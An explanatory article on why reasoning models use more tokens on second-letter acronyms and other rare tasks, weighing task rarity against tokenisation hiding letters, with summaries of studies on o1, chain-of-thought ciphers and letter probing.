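# Why reasoning models use more tokens on rare tasks: second-letter acronyms and what token counts show

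## How a reasoning model spends computation

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text before it gives an answer. In this text, called the reasoning trace, the model may restate the question, try a method, check a result and drop an approach that fails. OpenAI introduced the design to a wide public in September 2024 with a model named o1. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning (training by reward) with teaching the model to use the trace productively (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that work this way. Users cannot switch the trace off on several of Anthropic's models, including Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*.

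A reasoning model writes more text for some problems than for others, and the reason is not always obvious. For example, the first letters of cloud, apple and trunk give CAT, and their second letters give LPR. A person who can spell can work out either in a few seconds. Yet when McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 acronym problems of both kinds in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, it got nearly all of them right and used far more text on the second-letter ones.

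### Tokens and forward passes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Tokenisation splits text into tokens before the network receives it. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

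Tokenisation hides a word's letters from the model. The network receives each token as its entry number in the vocabulary and converts that number into a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. If "cloud" is a single token, as common words usually are, its letters do not appear in the input. A model can still learn from its training text that the second letter of "cloud" is "l", but it stores this as a fact about the word, whereas a human reader can see the letter on the page.

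The network computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software around the network picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run through all the network's layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

In a standard model, every forward pass goes through the same layers and uses about the same number of weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. The network cannot add layers when a question is hard, so the last digit of a long multiplication gets about as much arithmetic as the word "of". *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all these models, can accurately process only a limited amount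 of its input while producing a single token. According to Anthropic, a model that answers in one pass has no scratch work and cannot change its approach halfway.

A model can overcome both limits by writing more tokens. Each extra token adds another forward pass and gives later passes more text to use. In the acronym task, spelling out c, l, o, u, d turns the hidden letters into tokens, so the model can find the second letter by counting and then copy it. A model can also call an outside tool, such as a program that runs code, but it has to write tokens to make the call. Writing more text is therefore the main way a model can use more computation on a problem.

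### What a trace costs

A model needs about 2N operations to process a token, where N is the number of weights active for that token. The forward pass uses each active weight about once, multiplying an incoming number by the weight and adding the product to a running sum. Many large models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token. In *Ring-Zero*, for example, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights, of which 63 billion are active for any one token.

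Attention adds a second cost. In this step the network compares the current token with the earlier ones and draws information from them, so the work grows with the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues put the two costs together:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context × width

Context is the number of tokens in the text, and width is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network. The attention term comes from two matrix multiplications in every layer. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives the number of operations in each multiplication. Each one takes twice the width in operations for every pair of tokens, and half of the pairs are skipped because a token attends only to what comes before it.

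Suppose now that a model spends 100 tokens on CAT and 500 on LPR. These counts are invented to keep the sums simple. Let N be 63 billion and, for the attention term, assume an ordinary transformer of about that size, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Leaving out the question itself, the operations come to:

| | 100-token trace | 500-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (2N per token) | 12.6 trillion | 63 trillion |
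| Attention | 0.01 trillion | 0.33 trillion |
| Total | 12.6 trillion | 63.3 trillion |

Generating five times as many tokens takes 5.02 times as much arithmetic, because the computation for attention grows twenty-five-fold but starts very small. For traces of this length, counting tokens is therefore nearly as good as counting operations, and it is better than timing the model, since the time depends on the hardware. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that the neuroscientist Andrea Gregor de Varda counted tokens for this reason when comparing reasoning models with people.

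The match gets worse as traces grow. In the same imaginary model, attention costs as much as the weights once the context nears 100,000 tokens, and at 50,000 it already adds about half as much again to the price of each token. Such lengths do occur: OpenAI, in its guide for developers, gives a range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. (Tang and colleagues' model uses a cheaper form of attention in some of its layers, which pushes the crossing point further out.)

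### How training makes traces long

A model trained only to predict text rarely writes long worked solutions. Developers use reinforcement learning to change that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such method in full. The company's first model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 outputs for each training question, with the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. A fixed rule gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the format. The reward did not depend on the content or length of the reasoning.

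Each output then received a score, called its advantage, equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 outputs were correct and all kept to the format, each correct one scored about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training adjusted the weights to make the tokens of outputs with a positive score more likely and those of outputs with a negative score less likely.

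Training affects output length indirectly. If outputs that include checks or a second method are right more often, training makes such outputs more likely, and they are probably also longer. R1-Zero's average output grew steadily through training, while its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek cut outputs off at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and at 65,536 after that, and both length and accuracy jumped when the limit was raised.

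DeepSeek took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to give problems more thought, but that can't fully explain it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause in GRPO, the training algorithm DeepSeek used. GRPO divides each output's effect on the weights by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that much the same division makes outputs shorter in a related algorithm, GSPO. Neither effect was intended as a way to control trace length.

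It is unclear how much of this applies to o1, because OpenAI has not published the details of the model's training. McCoy and colleagues had only the company's general description to work from.

Developers have since added effort settings, which let users ask for more or less reasoning. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max" on some models. Tang and colleagues built a similar control into their model by training it with three different instructions, each with its own length limit. On competition mathematics, the model averaged 2,353 tokens at the low setting, 8,085 at the medium and 20,817 at the high. Its scores on the 2026 AIME were 68.8%, 90.8% and 91.4%. The same model can therefore use almost nine times as many tokens on the same kind of problem when only the instruction changes, so a token count means little unless you know the setting.

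### What a user sees of the trace

DeepSeek released its models openly, so anyone can run them and read the full traces. By contrast, OpenAI returns only the answer, the exact number of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic has a separate model write the summary, and its recent models return an empty block unless the user asks for one. Google also offers a summary and a token count. All three companies charge for the full trace, so the number of tokens billed does not match the text shown to the user.

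When OpenAI launched o1, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning traces as reasons for hiding them from users. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on its model's reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision as someone who builds software on such models.

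Because o1's reasoning trace is hidden, a researcher studying the acronym puzzle could find out how many tokens the model used on LPR, but not whether it spelled out the words, made a false start, or reached the right answer early and then checked it repeatedly. Any explanation of the extra tokens has to rest on how the count changes when the problem changes, or on models whose traces are open.

### Three differences in one pair of tasks

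CAT and LPR come from the same three words with one change in the instruction, but that change alters three things at once. The first is task frequency, which is how often a kind of task appears in training text. People often form acronyms from first letters but hardly ever from second letters. The second is the position of the letter. Ordinary text contains many clues to a word's first letter, such as initials and alphabetical lists, and far fewer to the letters after it. The third is answer probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, apart from the question. CAT is more likely than LPR because it is an everyday word, while LPR is not a word.

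Researchers can control for answer probability by choosing different words. The second letters of scare, father, study also give CAT, and the first letters of lemon, paper, river give LPR. Task frequency and letter position are much harder to separate, because asking for a different letter changes both.

There are four possible explanations for the extra tokens, and more than one may be true. The model may need more text because it has seen few second-letter acronyms in training, whereas it could answer a more familiar task almost from memory. It may also need to spell out the words before it can pick letters from them, because tokenisation hides the letters. The second-letter task may simply take more steps. Or training may have taught the model to write at length on some kinds of problem, whether or not the extra text helps.

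## The case that rarity drives the extra tokens

Second-letter acronyms are rare in training text. Before o1 existed, R. Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao, Dan Friedman, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths argued in a preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), that language models would probably have trouble with rare tasks. They made the argument again in a journal article, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words so far. They then ran the o1 study to see whether their earlier findings still held for a reasoning model.

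McCoy and colleagues identify the problem a system developed to solve and work out from that what it will do well or badly. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for goal, and compare it with explaining back pain by evolution. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, so an upright spine takes strains it did not evolve for. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word of internet text, and they expect this to affect its performance even on tasks that look nothing like prediction, such as decoding a cipher or sorting a list. These lasting effects are the "embers" of the paper's title.

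### From next-word prediction to errors

The argument uses Bayes' rule. Given an input, a model should choose the most probable output, and by Bayes' rule that is the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well an output fits the input. The second, the prior, measures how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so every other message should have a likelihood of zero and the prior should make no difference. But neural networks rarely produce a probability of exactly zero. Wrong messages keep a small likelihood, and a high prior can make one of them more probable than the right answer.

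For example, one test sentence says that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model's likelihood is 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.01 for the wrong one, but that the wrong one is 1,000 times more probable as English. Multiplying each likelihood by the sentence's relative probability gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 10 for "changed", so the model picks "changed". If the wrong sentence's likelihood were only 0.0001, its product would be 0.1, and the model would pick "chanted".

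Task frequency affects the size of that mistake. A model trained on few examples of a task has poor estimates of which outputs fit which inputs, so the prior has more influence. In extreme cases, the input hardly affects the output. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sentence about a university professor in a cipher that shifts each letter by 10 places, which is rare online. It returned the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

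McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted lower accuracy on rare tasks and on problems with improbable answers. They expected improbable inputs to matter less, because networks usually handle a new example of a known task better than a new task. These predictions are comparative and don't imply that models can't do rare tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* calls it remarkable that a next-word predictor can form acronyms at all.

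The argument predicts errors but not how much text a model writes. That was enough in 2023, when the researchers simply asked models for an answer, but the argument doesn't explain why o1 used more tokens on second-letter acronyms while making almost no errors.

### Building the pairs

To test the effect of task frequency, the researchers needed pairs of tasks that were about equally complex but not equally common. They later used five of these pairs on o1:

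| Task | Common variant | Rare variant | Grounds for calling it rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | Each letter moves 13 places | Each letter moves 12 places | Over 100 times less common in web text |
| Pig Latin | "main" becomes "ainmay" | "main" becomes "ainmuv" | The researchers invented it |
| Acronyms | First letters | Second letters | People rarely form them |
| Linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | Only the common one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit |
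| Sorting | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order | About 150 times less common in web text |

The frequencies for ciphers and sorting come from C4, a large collection of web pages. The article gives no count for acronyms, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Each acronym problem was a list of seven words. In the published example, the first letters of revolve, edifice, scrappy, panicky, outlast, negated, drizzle spell RESPOND, as do the second letters of prequel, leaping, ascetic, splurge, policed, invader, edifice. Because both lists have the same answer, answer probability cannot explain a difference between them. The researchers used 1,000 lists for each variant and 100 examples per condition for most other tasks. Their statistical tests also accounted for the length and probability of the inputs and outputs where these could matter.

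Letter position still differed between the two variants, but the researchers did test whether letter tasks are unfair to models that read tokens. They gave each model a spelling test and found that it could spell its tokens reliably.

The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, all now several generations old. Every model did much better on first-letter acronyms than on second-letter ones and sorted more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. On the linear functions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did significantly better with the temperature formula, Llama 3 showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.0 did badly on both. The difference was largest for ciphers, where GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and under 3% of those with any other shift.

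Pig Latin gave the cleanest evidence. English speakers disagree about what to add to a word that begins with a vowel, so "and" may become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In the Pile, a collection of text, the researchers found 68 descriptions that used "-way", 46 with "-ay", 26 with "-yay" and 8 with "-hay". They added a fifth version, "-say", that never occurred there. When models translated English into these versions, accuracy tended to be higher for the more common ones, and the version had a significant effect for four of the five models. GPT-4 scored 42% on the most common version and 23% on a rare one. All five versions have the same steps and differ only in the ending of some words, so the number of steps can't explain the result.

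Answer probability also affected accuracy. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. When models counted the words in a list, accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are the numbers people write most. On the acronym task, answer probability had a significant effect in four models but not in Claude 3.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that people depend less on familiarity than language models do, because someone who can decode one shift cipher can apply the same method to any other, but they did not test people on the same problems. When they asked GPT-4 to work through ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose, but task frequency and answer probability still affected it. It was therefore unclear whether a model trained to reason would still show these effects.

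### The results for o1

McCoy and colleagues tested the preview version of o1 from September 12, 2024, at its default settings. They left out tasks with large sets of examples because o1 was expensive to run. They thought reinforcement learning might weaken the effects of rarity, since it gives a model a goal other than next-word prediction. But o1 had probably also gone through a great deal of next-word training, which could preserve those effects.

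Task frequency had almost no effect on o1 when measured by accuracy alone. The model scored about the same on the common and rare variants in each of the five pairs, while all the older models had large gaps on at least some pairs. For acronyms, o1 got 100% of the first-letter ones right and 99.9% of the second-letter ones, a difference of one mistake in 1,000 lists.

The token counts told the two acronym tasks apart where accuracy could not. The median number of reasoning tokens was far higher for second letters than for first letters, and far higher for ciphers with a shift of 12 than for ciphers with a shift of 13. For Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, the medians for the two variants were almost identical. The study shows these medians only as bars in a chart, with a different scale for each task, and its text does not give the size of the gaps. (The caption of the chart has the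 common and rare variants the wrong way round, but the text and the abstract agree that the rare ones took more tokens.)

o1 used more tokens on the rarer task in two of the five pairs, which is modest support for the idea that rarity drives token use. The "-uv" version of Pig Latin hardly exists outside the researchers' own work, yet o1 used about as many tokens on it as on ordinary Pig Latin. Reverse alphabetical order is much rarer than alphabetical order, and o1 used no extra tokens on it either. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to lengthen a trace, and the second-letter task may also require different work from the first-letter task. McCoy and colleagues conclude that differences in task frequency go with differences in token use only some of the time.

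The accuracy gap returned when the researchers made some of the problems harder. They did this because accuracy can't be used to tell which variant is harder when a model gets nearly everything right. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with the letter i, so that o1 had to compare at least the second letters. It did substantially better on these lists in alphabetical order than in reverse. For ciphers, they used messages that were less probable as English. o1 did better on these at a shift of 13 than at 12, though it had done about equally well at both shifts with highly probable messages.

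Equal token counts are weak evidence that two tasks are equally hard for the model. In the sorting task, o1 used nearly the same number of tokens for both orders on the original lists, but reverse order was harder once the lists were difficult enough.

### Likely and unlikely answers

The effect of answer probability on o1 was more consistent. McCoy and colleagues tested it on four tasks: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping each article in a sentence with the word before it. In all four, o1 was less accurate and tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

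The researchers took the probable sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make less probable ones, they had another language model replace some words with unexpected but grammatical ones. They then shuffled the words to make the least probable sentences, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" A few decoded words narrow down the rest of an ordinary sentence much more than the rest of a shuffled one, so with shuffled sentences o1 may have had to work out more of the letters one by one, or to check an odd-looking result again.

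This result shows that o1's token counts vary with the statistics of text, as the argument from next-word prediction implies. But when both variants of the acronym puzzle spell RESPOND, the answer is equally probable in each, so the extra tokens on second letters must have another cause.

### How a bias could lengthen a trace

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of o1's sensitivity to probability. First, o1 may lean towards probable text when it writes its reasoning trace, as any model trained on text does. Second, if o1 in effect considers several lines of reasoning and settles on one, it may favour a line because its answer looks plausible. Yao, one of the researchers, had joined OpenAI by then but took no part in the speculation about o1, so nothing in the paper reflects inside knowledge.

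Both suggestions explain errors more easily than extra tokens. Getting from a bias to extra tokens requires another step, and the two possibilities given here are conjecture. A model might write a probable but wrong letter, then correct it and start again. Or it might reach the right answer but check it several times because it looks odd. Either would produce a high token count with nearly perfect accuracy, as in the second-letter task.

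Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) provide better evidence for the bias itself. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, they studied models that wrote out their working in full view, a practice called chain-of-thought. Older models did this when a prompt asked them to. The researchers had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter words in all 25 shift ciphers, one letter per line. Every word had exactly two tokens, which kept differences in tokenisation out of the comparison.

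Writing out the steps raised GPT-4's average accuracy from near zero on most shifts to 32%. But it was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic. Prabhakar and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to three influences.

The number of steps was one factor in GPT-4's accuracy. To undo a shift of n, a model can count n letters back or 26 − n letters forward, so the shortest route has min(n, 26 − n) steps. A shift of 25 needs 1 step, a shift of 12 needs 12 and a shift of 13 needs 13. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as expected if each hidden step had some chance of error. GPT-4 also sometimes counted the right number of letters in the wrong direction.

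Task frequency was another. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which has the longest route of all but is by far the most common cipher online. This makes the cipher pair the better of o1's two gaps as evidence for rarity, because a shift of 12 needs, if anything, slightly less counting than a shift of 13. (A shift of 13 does have one advantage besides being familiar: counting in the wrong direction leads to the same letter.)

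The third influence was answer probability. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of common words, such as "mariner", and 26% of meaningless strings, such as "xcbrouw".

The written steps did not always determine the answer. A model that has worked out S, T, A, Z may still write STAY, because STAY is a word. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in GPT-4's steps with its final answers, using 100 words for each combination of shift and answer probability:

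| Shift and type of answer | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

Of the 70 probable words that GPT-4 got right at a shift of 13, 55 followed steps that contained an error. Its steps were no better for this common cipher than for a rarer one, being entirely right for 16 of the probable words at a shift of 13 and for 26 at a shift of 4. GPT-4 did better at 13 because it more often gave a right answer in spite of wrong steps. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that in the common cipher it could either use the steps it had written or go straight from the coded word to the decoded one from memory, while in a rarer cipher it could use only the written steps.

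This idea links rarity to trace length more directly than either of the suggestions about o1. If a model can answer a familiar task almost directly, it can stop early, but it has to work through every letter of an unfamiliar variant. It could well be that first-letter acronyms are familiar enough for this shortcut and second-letter acronyms are not. The cipher experiment can't test the link because its prompt required one line per letter, so GPT-4 wrote about the same amount for familiar and unfamiliar ciphers.

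Another experiment suggests that the content of those lines mattered. The researchers told GPT-4 to follow the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, and accuracy fell to about the level without any steps. In another version, they asked it to think of the right letter without writing it down, which did not help either. Putting errors into the worked example in the prompt, however, made little difference. GPT-4 needed to write out the letters it decoded, at least in an unfamiliar task, and a model with the same need would have to use tokens to do so.

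### One model and a hidden trace

All the token results for the five pairs come from one preview model at one setting. Token use varies widely with the model and its effort setting, so the size of the gap is specific to o1 as of September 2024. The study can't show whether the gap persists in models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which have had far more reinforcement learning. A newer model may have seen enough letter puzzles in training to be familiar with second-letter acronyms.

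That possibility points to a problem with the measure of frequency. The researchers had to estimate how common a task was from public collections of web text. Those collections are a reasonable guide to what a model reads while it learns to predict words, but they don't cover the problems it practises on during reinforcement learning, where a developer can generate thousands of ciphers or word puzzles with a short program. A task can therefore be rare on the web but common in reinforcement learning. If that happened, the labels "common" and "rare" in the o1 study would be partly wrong, which might explain why some of the rare variants used no extra tokens.

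The other main limit is that the reasoning trace is hidden. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* uses the number of billed tokens as a stand-in for a model's total effort, but that number doesn't show whether the model spelled out seven words or checked an unfamiliar kind of answer three times. Only the repeated checking would be an effect of rarity in McCoy and colleagues' sense. Their word lists are public, so anyone can give the same problems to an open model and read its reasoning.

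## The case that letters are hard to read

Second-letter acronyms may take more tokens because the model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters, not because the task is rare. On this view, a word's first letter is almost immediately available from its token. The second letter is harder to get, and the surest way to get it is to spell out the word, which takes more tokens. *CUTE* (2024), a set of letter tasks by Edman, Schmid and Fraser, also starts from the point that tokens hide their letters.

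The spelling test that McCoy and colleagues gave their older models doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that can spell a word from start to finish may still fail to name one of its letters.

### How a model learns letters it never sees

Training gives a model a good deal of indirect evidence about spelling. To find out where this evidence comes from, Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small language models and tested them with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a vector inside a network. If it succeeds on new examples, the vector must contain information about that property. Sato and Sasano's probe used a token's embedding, the vector the network starts from, to predict whether the token contained a given letter. For their main model the probe scored 66.7%, compared with 50% for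 guessing. It scored 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more.

They then retrained the model on altered text. In one version they replaced every letter at random, which left no words, and the probe still scored 58.2%. The letter information could only have come from the tokeniser, whose merge rules affect which tokens can follow which. In another version they gave each token a fixed random spelling. This preserved grammar and meaning, but "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer looked alike, and the score fell to 53.8%. Much of a model's information about letters therefore seems to come from related words with similar spellings.

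In one of their experiments, which used a simplified tokeniser and meaningless text, the probe identified the third letter of a word-initial token 90.6% of the time and the first letter 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. At least in this artificial case, tokenisation alone provides no information about a word's first letter. If real models represent first letters well, they probably learn them from clues in the text, such as initials.

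The model also has to learn the same spelling many times. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) counted 22 different tokens that GPT-4 uses across versions of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, spaces and punctuation.

### Probing for the Nth letter

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) is the most detailed study of where letters become available inside a model. Hiraoka and Inui used four open models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Amber 6.7B. From each model's vocabulary, they took every token that begins a word and contains only lowercase letters, at least five of them, which gave 6,130 to 47,833 tokens per model. They left out words made of several tokens because splitting "tokens" into "token" and "s", for example, would reveal its last letter.

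They first asked the models to spell, with a few worked examples such as "hello : h e l l o". Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly and Amber 58.9%. All four models got the first letter right over 94% of the time. Accuracy fell at later positions but was still above 70% at the fifth letter.

Hiraoka and Inui then trained five probes on the embeddings, one for each of the first five letters. Each probe chose among the 26 letters of the alphabet, learned from 90% of the tokens and faced the other 10% as a test. In Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 the first-letter probe was right over 80% of the time. The probes for later letters did steadily worse, and they fell further and further behind the model's own spelling. So in these three models the first letter is mostly available before the first layer has done any work, and later letters are less so. (Amber, which has by far the smallest vocabulary,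 was different. Its embeddings revealed little even about the first letter.)

To see where the other letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui moved the probes to the output of each layer. They used the vector at the last token before the target letter. For the third letter of "token", for example, the model had already received "token: to", and the probe had to identify "k". In most of the models, accuracy was fairly high in the early layers, dropped in the middle and then rose sharply at one layer, which they call the breakthrough layer. In Llama 3, this layer was about 45% of the way through the network. After it, the probes identified letters at every position almost perfectly.

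At the breakthrough layer, the network seems to go back to the word it is spelling. In three of the four models, attention to that word's token was strongest at this layer. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the embedding doesn't hold the full spelling and that the later layers reconstruct it.

Their layer probes had one advantage over the embedding probes, though. When a layer probe was used to predict "k", the letters "t" and "o" were already in the text, which narrows down what can follow in an English word. Some of the improvement from the embedding to the upper layers may therefore come from the visible letters rather than the hidden ones. In an experiment on Llama 3, the researchers switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each position. Accuracy fell only modestly for the first two letters and much more from the third letter on. They take this as a sign that later letters depend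 more on context, which is consistent with this explanation of the probe results. The second letter was also closer to the first than to the fifth in this respect. The study therefore supports a gradual decline along the word, a weaker claim than a sharp divide between the first letter and all the others.

### Why spelling succeeds where naming fails

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* that Gemma 2 9B correctly spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token English words, but when asked whether a word contained a certain letter, it often answered yes for letters that weren't there. Llama 3.1 8B spelled "hello" correctly and then answered that it contained an "a", even though its working had ruled out all five letters.

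Spelling a word in order is easier because it splits the problem into steps that each fit into one forward pass. At each step, the model has the word and the letters written so far, and it needs only the next letter. It doesn't have to count, because the letters already written show its position. To name the second letter directly, the model has to work out which letter is second and retrieve it in a single pass, without any of the letters written out separately.

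Practice may matter too. Hiraoka and Inui describe spelling as a learned task that depends on its own heuristics, and they don't expect it to carry over to unfamiliar tasks such as spelling backwards. The small models that Rabe and colleagues trained fit this expectation. When asked to reverse words, they got none right and consistently wrote them forwards.

Spelling out turns the hard question into an easier one. For the second letter of "cloud", it goes like this:

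| Forward pass | Text so far | What the network has to do | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cloud: | Recover the first letter, which is mostly available in the embedding | c |
| 2 | cloud: c | Recover the letter that follows "c" in this word | l |
| 3 | cloud: c l | Recover the next letter | o |
| 4 | cloud: c l o | Recover the next letter | u |
| 5 | cloud: c l o u | Recover the last letter | d |
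| 6 | cloud: c l o u d. The second letter is | Find the second item in a visible list and copy it | l |

The first five passes still depend on what the model has learned about the word. By the sixth, every letter is a separate token with its own position in the text, so the model can read the letters directly. If the task requires only the second letter, the model could stop after pass 2, but models that have learned to spell have mostly learned to spell whole words.

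The seven words whose second letters give RESPOND have seven letters each, so spelling them all out takes 49 letter tokens, or roughly twice that if the model puts a separator between letters. Writing only the first two letters of each takes 14. Spelling each word once can therefore explain a gap of up to about a hundred tokens. If o1's gap was much larger than that, the model must also have been doing something else, such as spelling the words again to check them.

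Pass 6 isn't trivial either. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave models short lists of visible items and asked for the item at a certain position, without letting them reason first. Counting from the start was the easiest version. On lists of 20 letters, accuracy rose from 22.9% for a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion weights to 83.9% for one with 9 billion, and some larger models came close to a perfect score. Counting from the end was far harder, and the same 9-billion model scored 16.1%. Even Claude Opus 4.6, given a list of four letters, got the second-to-last one wrong 27% of the time. The second letter of a word is close to the start of a short list, so it is about as easy as this task gets. An acronym made from second-to-last letters would probably need much more text.

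Xiong and colleagues also tested whether separated letters help. They put spaces between the letters of 1,000 words before asking a model to edit them, and the probability it gave to the correct first token of the answer rose by a median of 143%. They then wrote a prompt that made models spell the word, edit the separate letters and put the word back together. One of the tasks was to insert a given letter after every occurrence of another:

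| Accuracy at inserting letters | Four worked examples | Told to reason step by step | Told to spell first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 5% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 46% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 12% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 10% | 51% |

Writing more text helped these models little unless the text contained the separated letters, which is what we would expect if hidden letters were the obstacle. But all four models are old, and none had the reinforcement learning that teaches a reasoning model to choose its own steps.

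### The objection from CharBench

Researchers often blame tokenisation when models fail at letter tasks. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026), for instance, calls it "a key factor". If so, the way a tokeniser splits a word should affect how well a model handles its letters. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this on a large scale and found that the split hardly matters for some tasks.

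They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a text collection and wrote four kinds of question about them. Two were counting tasks, which asked how often a letter appears in the string or how many different letters it has. The other two were indexing tasks, which asked for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had to reply with only a number. On average, they were right 77.3% of the time when counting one letter and 48.0% when counting different letters. They did worse on positions, averaging 43.6% for first occurrences and 32.4% for last ones.

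Uzan and Pinter then measured how strongly properties of the words correlated with accuracy. In the single-letter counting task, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.05 with the number of tokens in the word, −0.21 with the word's length, and −0.31 with the number of times the letter occurred. Models mostly miscounted because the word was long or the letter occurred several times, and the number of tokens made almost no difference.

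This is a serious problem for the popular account of why models miscount the letters in "strawberry", but less of a problem for the explanation of second letters, for two reasons. The first is that almost every word in the test had tokens of more than one letter. Comparing a two-token word with a three-token word can show whether one way of hiding letters is worse than another, but not what would happen if no letters were hidden, as when a word is already spelled out.

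Second, indexing did depend on tokenisation, specifically on the length of the token that contained the letter. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, this length was the strongest correlate of accuracy in both indexing tasks, at −0.25 for first occurrences and −0.26 for last ones. Uzan and Pinter conclude that longer tokens obscure the positions of their letters. The difference between the two kinds of task makes sense, because a model can correctly report that "cloud" contains one "l" without being able to locate it. Choosing a second letter is an indexing task in reverse, since the model gets a position and has to find the letter.

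A correlation of −0.25 is still small. It corresponds to about 6% of the variation in right and wrong answers, so token length is one of several influences. Another is the letter's position. When models looked for a letter's first occurrence, they tended to be less accurate the later it appeared in the word, with an average correlation of −0.31.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tried to separate the effect of hidden letters from the effect of unfamiliar words. They gave open models English words and random strings of the same lengths, with tasks such as giving a string's length or checking for a letter. The random strings are completely unfamiliar, but more of their letters are visible because they break into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in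 23 of those, so visible letters usually mattered more than familiarity in these cases. But the other 172 comparisons showed no significant difference, and without reasoning the models gave the right length for 97.7% of single-token English words. A model can evidently learn some facts about a word's letters very well without seeing any of them.

### Supplying the letters directly

If hidden letters are the obstacle, adding the spelling to each token's embedding should help. Rabe and colleagues did this with "spelling bee embeddings". They gave each possible byte (for English text, each character) its own vector. For every token, they rotated the vectors of its first 16 bytes by amounts that depend on their positions, added them up and averaged the result with the ordinary embedding. Without the rotation, "cat" and "act" would have the same sum.

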